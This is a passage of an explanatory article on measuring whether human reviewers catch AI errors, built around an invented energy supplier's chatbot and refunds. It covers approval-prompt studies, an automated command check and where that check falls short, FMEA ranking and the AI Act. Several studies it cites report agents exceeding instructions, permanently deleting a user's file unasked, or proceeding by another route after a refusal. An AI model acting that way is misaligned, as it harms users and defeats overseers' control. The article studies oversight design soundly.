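- **Intent preview.** The agent shows its plan before acting. After an airline cancels a flight, the preview lists the refund, the new booking, the message to the hotel and the email with the new itinerary. The user can accept the plan, edit it or take over.
- **Autonomy dial.** For each type of task, the user decides whether the agent may only make suggestions, propose plans, act after confirmation or act alone.
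- **Explainable rationale.** The agent gives a short reason for what it did, such as the user's earlier approval of same-day, non-stop rebookings.
- **Confidence signal.** A percentage or symbol indicates how certain the system is.
- **Action audit and undo.** A log lists every action with an undo button, and states any deadline, such as 15 minutes.
- **Escalation pathway.** When the agent is unsure, it asks a question, offers options or passes the task to a person.

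The patterns give conflicting advice about small payments. Yocco calls an intent preview non-negotiable for a financial transaction "of any amount", but he also gives disputing charges under $50 as an example of a task that an agent may do alone. The supplier's automatic refunds resemble these disputes.

His suggested targets also reward inattention. He wants users to accept more than 85% of plans without edits, and would turn off automation for a task if users undid more than 5% of its actions. Suppose the supplier's system pays 600 refunds a month, 30 of them wrong, and staff notice and reverse two. That is 0.3% of all refunds. Even if they reversed all 30, the rate would only reach 5%, and the automation would stay on. (These figures are invented too.)

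Another of his tests is more useful to an auditor. Ten seconds after the preview disappears, the researcher asks participants to list the plan's steps. Participants who can't probably didn't read the plan, though someone who remembers the steps might still miss a wrong one.

Undo can also lead people to check less. Yocco expects undo to make users more willing to delegate, and counts it as a success if they let the agent act alone within a week of using undo. More actions would then go ahead without approval, and users would have to notice any errors afterwards.

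### What approval rates reveal

A permission prompt makes the user the first person to check an AI's action, provided they can recognise a bad one before clicking "allow". Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer and may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of approval prompts in real use. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

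Experienced users give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising the agent instead of approving each step, but the figures don't show whether their interruptions caught errors. The differences may also arise partly because people who disliked the tool stopped using it before their 750th session.

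A 97% approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that people aren't reading them. Suppose 3 of every 100 proposed commands are harmful. A careful reviewer rejects those three and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects three at random without reading them also approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the harmful commands.

A seeded test can measure whether users catch a dangerous command before approving it. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

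The testers were not working on their own projects, so a dangerous command could not damage anything they cared about. Programmers protecting their own work might be more careful, though real dangers can also be less obvious than those in the test. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which is a reason to replicate them independently.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes the work as a whole. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate is evidence that they pay attention to plans, not that they catch errors in them.

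Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. People reported this about themselves, so they may overstate how careful they are. The researchers warn against tools that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

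Yan tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven on average. Some of these approvals were not clearly mistakes. For example, 88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and the average falls to 32% without that action. But about a third of the group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants generally felt in control whichever approval system they used.

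### Fewer approvals or more?

The case for fewer approvals is that routine prompts use up the attention people need for dangerous ones. Anthropic's automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. In the test, it stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Like the supplier's second agent, the testers mostly caught what the other check had already caught. They rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so adding their approval would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

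The check performs less well on real cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

A team can also reserve approval prompts for the actions that matter most. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool for scientific computing whose agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job. They must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because such a change could alter their own permissions. Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write code without prompts but returns to manual approval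 for work that affects other teams.

One argument for requiring more approvals is that it is hard to choose which actions need one. Yan had a language model sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, then simulated rules that each blocked one category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. If a similar system decided when to ask for approval, some dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone being asked.

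Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful either. A second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had approved the other eight actions, and allowed 46% of the seven unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so they can't show what happens after months of prompts. Some members of the third group also joined later and weren't randomly assigned.

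Users who approve steps during a task can also catch an early mistake before later steps depend on it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of waiting until the end. But when one of their own interviewees rejected several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

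On balance, the evidence supports prompting users before actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people, and prompting them less often for actions that someone can undo and is likely to notice. The prompt also needs to include information that helps the user check the action. A support agent can't check a refund from "Refund £45?" alone, but can spot the mistake from "Refund £45 exit fee? This tariff has a £45 exit fee".

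### Touchpoint D: the automatic refund

The customer is the first person to see the wrong £45 refund, when the notice arrives, but has a motive to stay silent and may believe the chatbot. The billing clerk could find the mistake weeks later, after the money has gone, so nobody can be relied on to catch it in time.

Other refund errors are easier to catch. If the system wrongly refuses a refund, the customer sees the refusal immediately and has a reason to complain.

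Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found four ways of overseeing agents: setting limits in advance, planning together, monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards. A spending cap sets a limit in advance, a delay window allows monitoring before money is sent, and checking a daily sample is a review afterwards.

To compare them, suppose again that the system pays 600 refunds a month, or 20 a day, and that 30 of the 600 are wrong. Half of all refunds are for £20 or less and average £12, and the rest average £40. Ten of the wrong refunds are small and 20 are larger, so they cost the supplier £920 a month. An agent needs three minutes to check a refund and catches 60% of the wrong ones. All these figures are invented.

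If the supplier lowered the cap on each automatic refund from £50 to £20, agents would check 300 refunds a month and stop 12 wrong ones, and the cost of errors would fall to £440. A separate cap on each day's total would limit losses from a software fault. If a fault refunded £45 to 5,000 customers overnight, every payment would be under the £50 cap, and the supplier would lose £225,000. A daily cap of £1,000, about twice the normal total, would stop the system after 22 of these refunds.

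Holding each refund for 24 hours prevents errors only if someone reviews it during that time. If a human agent checked all 20 refunds each day, they would stop 18 wrong ones a month, but customers would wait a day longer for money they were owed. The delay also has to fit the team's working hours, because a refund held on Friday evening would go out on Saturday, before anyone returned to work.

**A daily sample review.** A tariff specialist could check five randomly chosen refunds each day after payment. If she recognised every error she saw, she would find seven or eight of the 30, though the supplier might not bother to pursue a former customer for £45. The review is more useful for finding a fault that keeps recurring. If one fault causes a wrong refund every day, the chance that she has seen at least one after *n* days is:

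1 − 0.75ⁿ

That gives 76% after five days and 94% after ten, whereas the billing clerk might not notice for weeks. She has to check refunds against the tariff terms, because the case record repeats the chatbot's mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

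| Safeguard | Who could stop or find a wrong refund, and when | Wrong refunds paid each month | Staff time each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The billing clerk, weeks after payment | 30 | None |
| £20 cap on automatic refunds | An agent, before payment, if the refund is over £20 | 18 | 15 hours |
| 24-hour delay without a reviewer | The billing clerk, weeks after payment | 30 | None |
| 24-hour delay with every refund checked | An agent, before payment | 12 | 30 hours |
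| Daily sample of five | The specialist, within a day of payment, for one refund in four | 30, until she finds a recurring fault and the team fixes it | 7.5 hours |

The results for the cap and the delay depend on agents catching 60% of errors, which may be optimistic when 95% of the refunds are correct. If agents caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, checking every refund would take 30 hours a month and stop about four wrong ones, worth roughly £125.

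## How does a design review close the gaps?

The energy supplier now has a map of its support tool, a list of who could catch each error and an estimate of how many errors get through. In a design review, the people who build, manage and use the tool decide together what to change and how to tell whether the change worked. Trust audits have no standard design review, so the procedure here combines product-design guides with a risk method from engineering.

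### The meeting

*Errors + graceful failure*, a worksheet from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, describes a similar meeting. It recommends gathering as many leads from different departments as possible in one room, then spending about an hour listing errors and half an hour planning how to monitor them. The supplier would invite the product manager, an engineer, a designer, the tariff manager and the researcher who ran the seeded test. The meeting also needs the head of support, who can change the agents' quotas. An agent and a billing clerk should come too, because they know which checks people really make at the end of a long shift.

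Everyone reads the map, the table of first checkers and the measured escapes before the review. The group then takes one gap at a time and decides whether to fix it, accept it or switch off the feature. Accepting a gap can be reasonable if the error does little harm, such as a misspelt street name, but the record should name the person who accepted it. For every other gap, the record should list an owner, a fix, a test that would show the fix worked, and a date for the next audit.

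The consultancy BCG advises companies to design human oversight while they are writing the business case, and to include review time in it. Otherwise managers set efficiency targets that leave no time for careful checking.

Teams may also struggle to find time for the meeting. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in paediatric and adolescent hospital care proposed 19 topics for risk assessments over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven for lack of time and three because the person responsible thought an assessment was unnecessary. Whoever ran the unit or process always decided whether to go ahead. A product manager with a launch date would have a similar conflict of interest, so someone else should be able to insist on a review.

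### Microsoft's overreliance framework

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* provides questions for the design review. According to the framework, people typically accept wrong or incomplete output because the product's design makes errors hard to spot. Product managers, engineers and user researchers first assess the risk of overreliance using three factors.

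| Risk factor | What the team asks | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes | What kinds of mistake occur, how often, and how easily can users detect them? | Systematic measurement, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), user feedback |
| Impact of overreliance | What happens when users accept a mistake, and how does this differ between uses and between low and high stakes? | Impact assessment |
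| User characteristics | Which users face more risk, such as people who are new to the task or who trust AI highly? | Existing research, user surveys |

Microsoft notes that people are more likely to encounter frequent mistakes but may find rare ones harder to detect, so a low error rate doesn't answer the first question.

Microsoft suggests that teams imagine the news headline if users overrelied on their product. In its example, a product's documents leave out information, and its users are new to their jobs and know little about AI. The headline is "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." The energy supplier's headline might be "Energy firm told customers they could leave free, then charged them £45". The exercise makes a vague risk concrete, but it favours dramatic failures. Headlines are a poor way to rank gaps, because a thousand slightly wrong account balances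 would never make the news.

The second half of the framework sets three design goals and pairs each with ways to test whether the product meets it.

| Design goal | Possible changes | What the team checks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users a realistic picture of the system | Introductory screens, tooltips, disclaimers | Do users know that AI is present, what it does and what mistakes it makes? | Usability testing |
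| | Messages about how the system works | Do users understand, for example, that it generates text and doesn't just retrieve it? | Heuristic evaluation, user research |
| Signal when to verify | Marks on doubtful text, pauses, questions, confirmation steps | Do users understand that they need to review the output, and does the product encourage them to? | Cognitive walkthrough, usability testing |
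| Make verification easier | Sources and explanations | Are these easy to find, reliable, accessible to people with disabilities, and useful for judging the output? | Usability testing of accuracy, time and satisfaction |

In usability testing, researchers watch people use the product to complete a task. In a heuristic evaluation, specialists compare the screens with a list of design principles, so no users are needed. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task and ask at each step whether a user would know what to do.

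Microsoft limits the framework to content grounded in a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. The supplier's chatbot fits if it answers from the current tariff table. The case summary is harder to place because its source is a conversation that may already contain the chatbot's mistake. The framework mostly doesn't cover the automatic refund. Microsoft notes only that the risk is higher when the AI acts without giving users a chance to review.

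Microsoft also warns that many of these changes can backfire. Explanations can raise trust even when they are wrong, and the experiments on citations found that the mere presence of sources can too. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) trace the three goals to barriers that researchers had observed in several studies, and they consider it essential to test each change with users. The supplier should give accuracy in those tests more weight than satisfaction, because people in earlier experiments performed best with the designs they liked least.

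The framework focuses on the product's users, so it could miss the new tenant who gets a bill for energy someone else used. It also has no method for ranking gaps.

### Google's guidebook and the HAX guidelines

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, the chapter that accompanies Google's worksheet, sorts errors by whether users perceive them. In a context error, the system works as intended but makes a wrong assumption about what the user wants. In a failstate, the system can't provide the right answer, or any answer. In a background error, the system is wrong but neither it nor the user detects the mistake. The exit-fee answer is a background error, as are most errors that a trust audit looks for.

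PAIR warns that background errors can do serious damage if they go undetected for long, and that user feedback is unlikely to reveal them, so it recommends a dedicated quality assurance process. It also tells designers that they needn't worry about explaining these errors in the interface, because users can't see them. This advice seems to overlook that the interface can make some of these errors visible. For example, showing the tariff clause beside the chatbot's answer would let some customers see the mistake.

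The worksheet also misses errors that users don't notice. For each error, the team records the users, stakes, type and source, then fills in "Why the user thinks this is an error". Nobody can complete that line if the user hasn't noticed the error. To use the worksheet for a trust audit, a team can replace the line with two others, one for the first checker and one for the measured catch rate. The team should also add rechecks and seeded errors to PAIR's suggested sources of information, which include customer service reports, social media, product metrics and user research.

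PAIR's lists of risks and stakes help judge how severe an error is. Errors are riskier when the user is a novice, is multitasking or needs one exact answer, and the stakes are higher for health, safety and money. An exit fee has one right answer and costs money, so an error about it rates high on both risk and stakes. PAIR also treats very high system confidence as a sign of lower risk, but a model can report high confidence in a false fee.

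Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, introduced in 2019 and now part of its Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit, contains 18 guidelines for the user's first contact with an AI product, ordinary use, moments when the AI is wrong, and changes over time. A team uses the accompanying workbook to choose which guidelines matter most for its product. Microsoft also provides a playbook that generates likely failures for the team to test, and these could supply examples of wrong outputs for the map.

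Guideline 9, "Support efficient correction", recommends making mistakes easy to repair. One design for this, Microsoft's *Pattern 9A*, lets users change a wrong classification. As Glassman and colleagues pointed out, this helps only people who have noticed the mistake. The supplier could use Microsoft's overreliance questions to prepare the meeting, PAIR's worksheet to run it and the HAX guidelines to find possible fixes. It would still have to decide which gap to fix first.

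### Ranking the gaps

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of listing how each part of a process could fail and ranking the failures. It began as a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). A team maps the process, lists the possible failures with their causes and effects, and rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. As Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains, a 10 means that the failure is severe, very likely to occur or impossible to detect in advance. Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

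risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The audit's measurements are most useful for setting the detection rating. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) calls the ratings subjective, because reliable data are often missing. Its detection scale runs from less than a 0.01% chance that a failure goes undetected to more than 20%. The supplier can't use that scale, because agents who miss 35% of wrong fees and customers who miss 90% of the chatbot's errors would both get the worst rating.

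The supplier instead gives one point for every ten percentage points of missed errors. Customers therefore get a 9. Agents get a 5, one point more than the seeded test suggests, because they probably miss more errors in ordinary work. Nobody has measured the billing clerks, so their 9 is a guess. (All the ratings are invented.)

| Gap | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
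| A. The chatbot gives the wrong exit fee | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |
| B. The email draft gives the wrong exit fee | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| C. The case summary gives the wrong exit fee | 5 | 4 | 9 | 180 |
| C. The case summary omits the dialysis machine | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The chatbot sensibly comes first, but the error that could endanger someone's life comes last. Many organisations act only on scores above a threshold such as 100 or 125. Sensemore, a vendor with an online FMEA calculator, says no standard sets these numbers. With a threshold of 125, the team would drop the dialysis machine from its list.

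This happens because multiplication lets a low rating on one scale offset a high rating on another. A failure rated 9×2×5 and one rated 3×6×5 both score 90, although the first does far more serious harm. The ratings are also only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

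Small disagreements can also change the order. If the team had guessed 6 instead of 9 for the billing clerks, the wrong fee in the case summary would score 120 and fall below the email draft.

A better rule is to rank gaps by severity first, then use occurrence and detection to separate those of similar severity. The dialysis machine then comes first, followed by the chatbot, the email draft and the wrong fee in the summary. The car industry has made a similar change. According to Sensemore, the current handbook from the trade bodies AIAG and VDA replaces the product of the three ratings with a lookup table, so that a low occurrence or detection score can't hide a high severity.

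Ranking by severity also has a weakness, because almost any error could lead to disaster if enough unlikely events followed. The team should give a 10 only if it can trace a plausible error path from the output to the harm. If it can estimate the number of escapes and their cost, as it did for the refunds, it can compare those gaps in pounds a month instead of using ratings.

FMEA also looks at one component at a time. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* says it cannot detect complex failures of a whole system. In the exit-fee case, the chatbot, the email desk and the refund system each passed on the same mistake, and four separate rows would not show this. The team therefore needs to keep using the map of the full path. It should also list organisational failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes unclear escalation paths, automation bias and weak change control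 among the conditions that determine whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

### Choosing a fix

The team considers possible fixes in the following order, starting with those that depend least on someone noticing the error. This order is a synthesis.

1. Do not generate the output. An AI that never writes about exit fees can't get them wrong.
2. Answer from fixed text. The AI identifies the question, and the software shows a sentence that a person has approved.
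3. Delay the action or make it reversible, and make sure someone will look at it in the meantime.
4. Add a reviewer who has the evidence, knowledge, time and power to stop the error.
5. Help the user check, for example by quoting the tariff clause beside the answer.
6. Make correction and redress easy.

Sensemore explains this order in its advice on machinery. Making a failure less frequent prevents some failures, while better detection only finds them sooner and doesn't help when the detection itself fails. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* similarly suggests switching completely from automation to manual control after an error with a high-risk outcome.

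The first two fixes also reduce the product's usefulness the most. A chatbot that refused every question would make no mistakes, but customers would stop using it. The first two fixes suit narrow topics where errors have serious consequences and the right answer is already written down. The others suit questions that nobody could list in advance.

Redress is the last fix, and every product needs it because some errors will get past the others. Google PAIR's *Be accountable for errors* recommends giving users access to a person and changing the product so that others don't meet the same problem. The supplier could go further when one customer proves that the chatbot gave the wrong fee. Staff could search for everyone who received the same answer and waive their fees too. Otherwise only people who complain would get their money back.

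For the chatbot (A), the supplier can use fixed text to answer questions about exit fees. Once a customer has logged in, the software looks up their tariff and shows the approved sentence on the fee and any waiver. Customers who haven't logged in get instructions for finding their tariff. If fixed text cut the error rate for these answers from 20% to 2%, three of the 150 answers a week would be wrong instead of 30. The remaining risk is that the software doesn't recognise a question as being about exit fees. For example, "Can I leave whenever I like?" doesn't mention a fee, so the chatbot might answer it in its own words.

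**The email draft (B).** The draft can take the same approved sentence from the tariff records, so the agent no longer has to remember the waiver. Agents would still write the rest of the reply, and they need enough time to check it. If 800 emails a month concern fees, allowing three minutes for each check instead of 90 seconds would take 20 more hours of staff time a month, which the business case for the tool should include. New agents could also pass disputed fees to a colleague who knows the tariffs.

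**The case summary (C).** The supplier can stop the AI from stating what a customer owes and show the figures from the billing system instead. It can also copy the customer's own sentence about a medical need into a separate field at the top of the account. The software that finds the sentence could miss an unusual phrase such as "the machine that cleans my blood", so agents should also ask about medical equipment when they speak to a customer and record the answer themselves.

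The meeting would deal with the automatic refund in the same way, by choosing among the caps, delays and sample checks already compared.

### The record and the next audit

The record for the four gaps might look like this. The targets and dates are invented.

| Gap | Owner | Fix | Test that would show it worked | Next audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Missing medical need | Head of billing | Customer's own words in a separate field | All of 50 old conversations that mention medical equipment produce an entry | In one month |
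| A. Wrong exit fee from the chatbot | Tariff manager | Approved sentence from the tariff records | At least 196 of 200 past questions about leaving get the right answer | In three months |
| B. Wrong fee or missing waiver in an email | Head of support | Approved sentence, and three minutes for each check | Agents catch at least 45 of 60 seeded omissions | In three months |
| C. Wrong fee in the case summary | Head of billing | Figures from the billing system | A recheck of 100 closed accounts finds no balance that relied on an AI statement | In six months |

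Each owner controls what has to change. The team sets the targets before it runs the tests, so nobody can declare a disappointing result good enough. It should also decide what happens after a failure. For example, if the chatbot answered only 170 of the 200 questions correctly, the supplier could send all questions about leaving to an agent until the software improved.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a gap has closed. Even if all 50 conversations produced an entry, the software could still miss up to about 6% of such cases. The email test is more informative. Agents caught 5 of 20 omissions before the change, so catching 45 of 60 afterward would be too large an improvement to attribute to chance.

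The product may change before the next scheduled review, so certain events should also trigger one. In the hospital study, four of the eight completed assessments followed the start of a new process, three followed a change to an existing one, and one followed a reported adverse event. The supplier should likewise repeat the review after a new model or new instructions for it, a change in tariffs or quotas, or any serious complaint. It also needs its AI vendor to announce model changes in advance.

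Before switching models, the team can rerun the 200 questions in an afternoon. It should then repeat the seeded test with the new model's drafts, because the agents' old catch rate may no longer apply.

BCG suggests that, between audits, companies compare the share of outputs reviewers reject with the error rate found in testing. If a company expects 20% of answers to be wrong and reviewers flag 5%, the reviewers are probably missing errors, or the system is performing differently than it did in testing. A matching rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching the errors, because reviewers who rejected answers at random could also match it.

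BCG also recommends planting occasional errors and telling reviewers when they miss one. It claims these reminders are often enough to keep people careful but gives no figures, and the research on visual search was less encouraging.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

For some products, the law will require part of this work. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the AI Act demands of high-risk systems. Developers must design them, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. A developer can build the safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

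- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop

These five abilities cover much of what a first checker needs, including knowledge and power, but not time. A company could meet all five without looking at its quotas, although a regulator might not accept that as effective oversight.

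A reviewer can know about automation bias and still miss errors, so awareness is also a weaker test than a measured catch rate. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval tends to miss the same errors.

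These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, which originally had to comply by 2 August 2026.

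A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The supplier's tool could come under these rules if the company operated in the EU and used AI to assess customers' credit before offering them a tariff. In a December 2023 credit case, before the Act came into force, the EU's Court of Justice found that decisions nominally made by people were effectively automated. According to BCG, the staff had routinely relied on a computer's score alone.

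### Do these reviews reduce errors?

No study appears to have tested whether a design review like this one reduces the number of AI errors that reach users. Microsoft says overreliance is not a solved problem and expects its framework to change.

FMEA has a longer history, but it is easier to show that it finds possible failures than that it prevents them. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, one hospital's team listed 378 potential failures and judged 18 unacceptable, while another's listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The researchers concluded that the method was highly capable of identifying failures, and the teams recommended corrections, but the counts don't show whether patients came to less harm. The counts could differ between the hospitals because of the care they gave or because of how the two teams drew up their lists.

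A company can at least check whether its list is realistic. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the work of two hospital teams by observing the process the teams had mapped, showing the teams' findings to other professionals and comparing those findings with the hospital's incident reports. The supplier could likewise show its list to an agent who wasn't at the meeting and check a year of customer complaints for recurring errors that the review missed.

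To test whether a fix works, the supplier could give the new email screen to a randomly chosen half of its agents and plant the same kinds of error in both groups' queues. A before-and-after comparison would be less reliable, since the model, the tariffs and the staff may all change in the meantime. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the supplier would need about 150 planted errors in each group, and somewhat more if agents differ greatly in skill. Spread over three months, the planted errors would raise the share of wrong drafts from 4% to about 5%.
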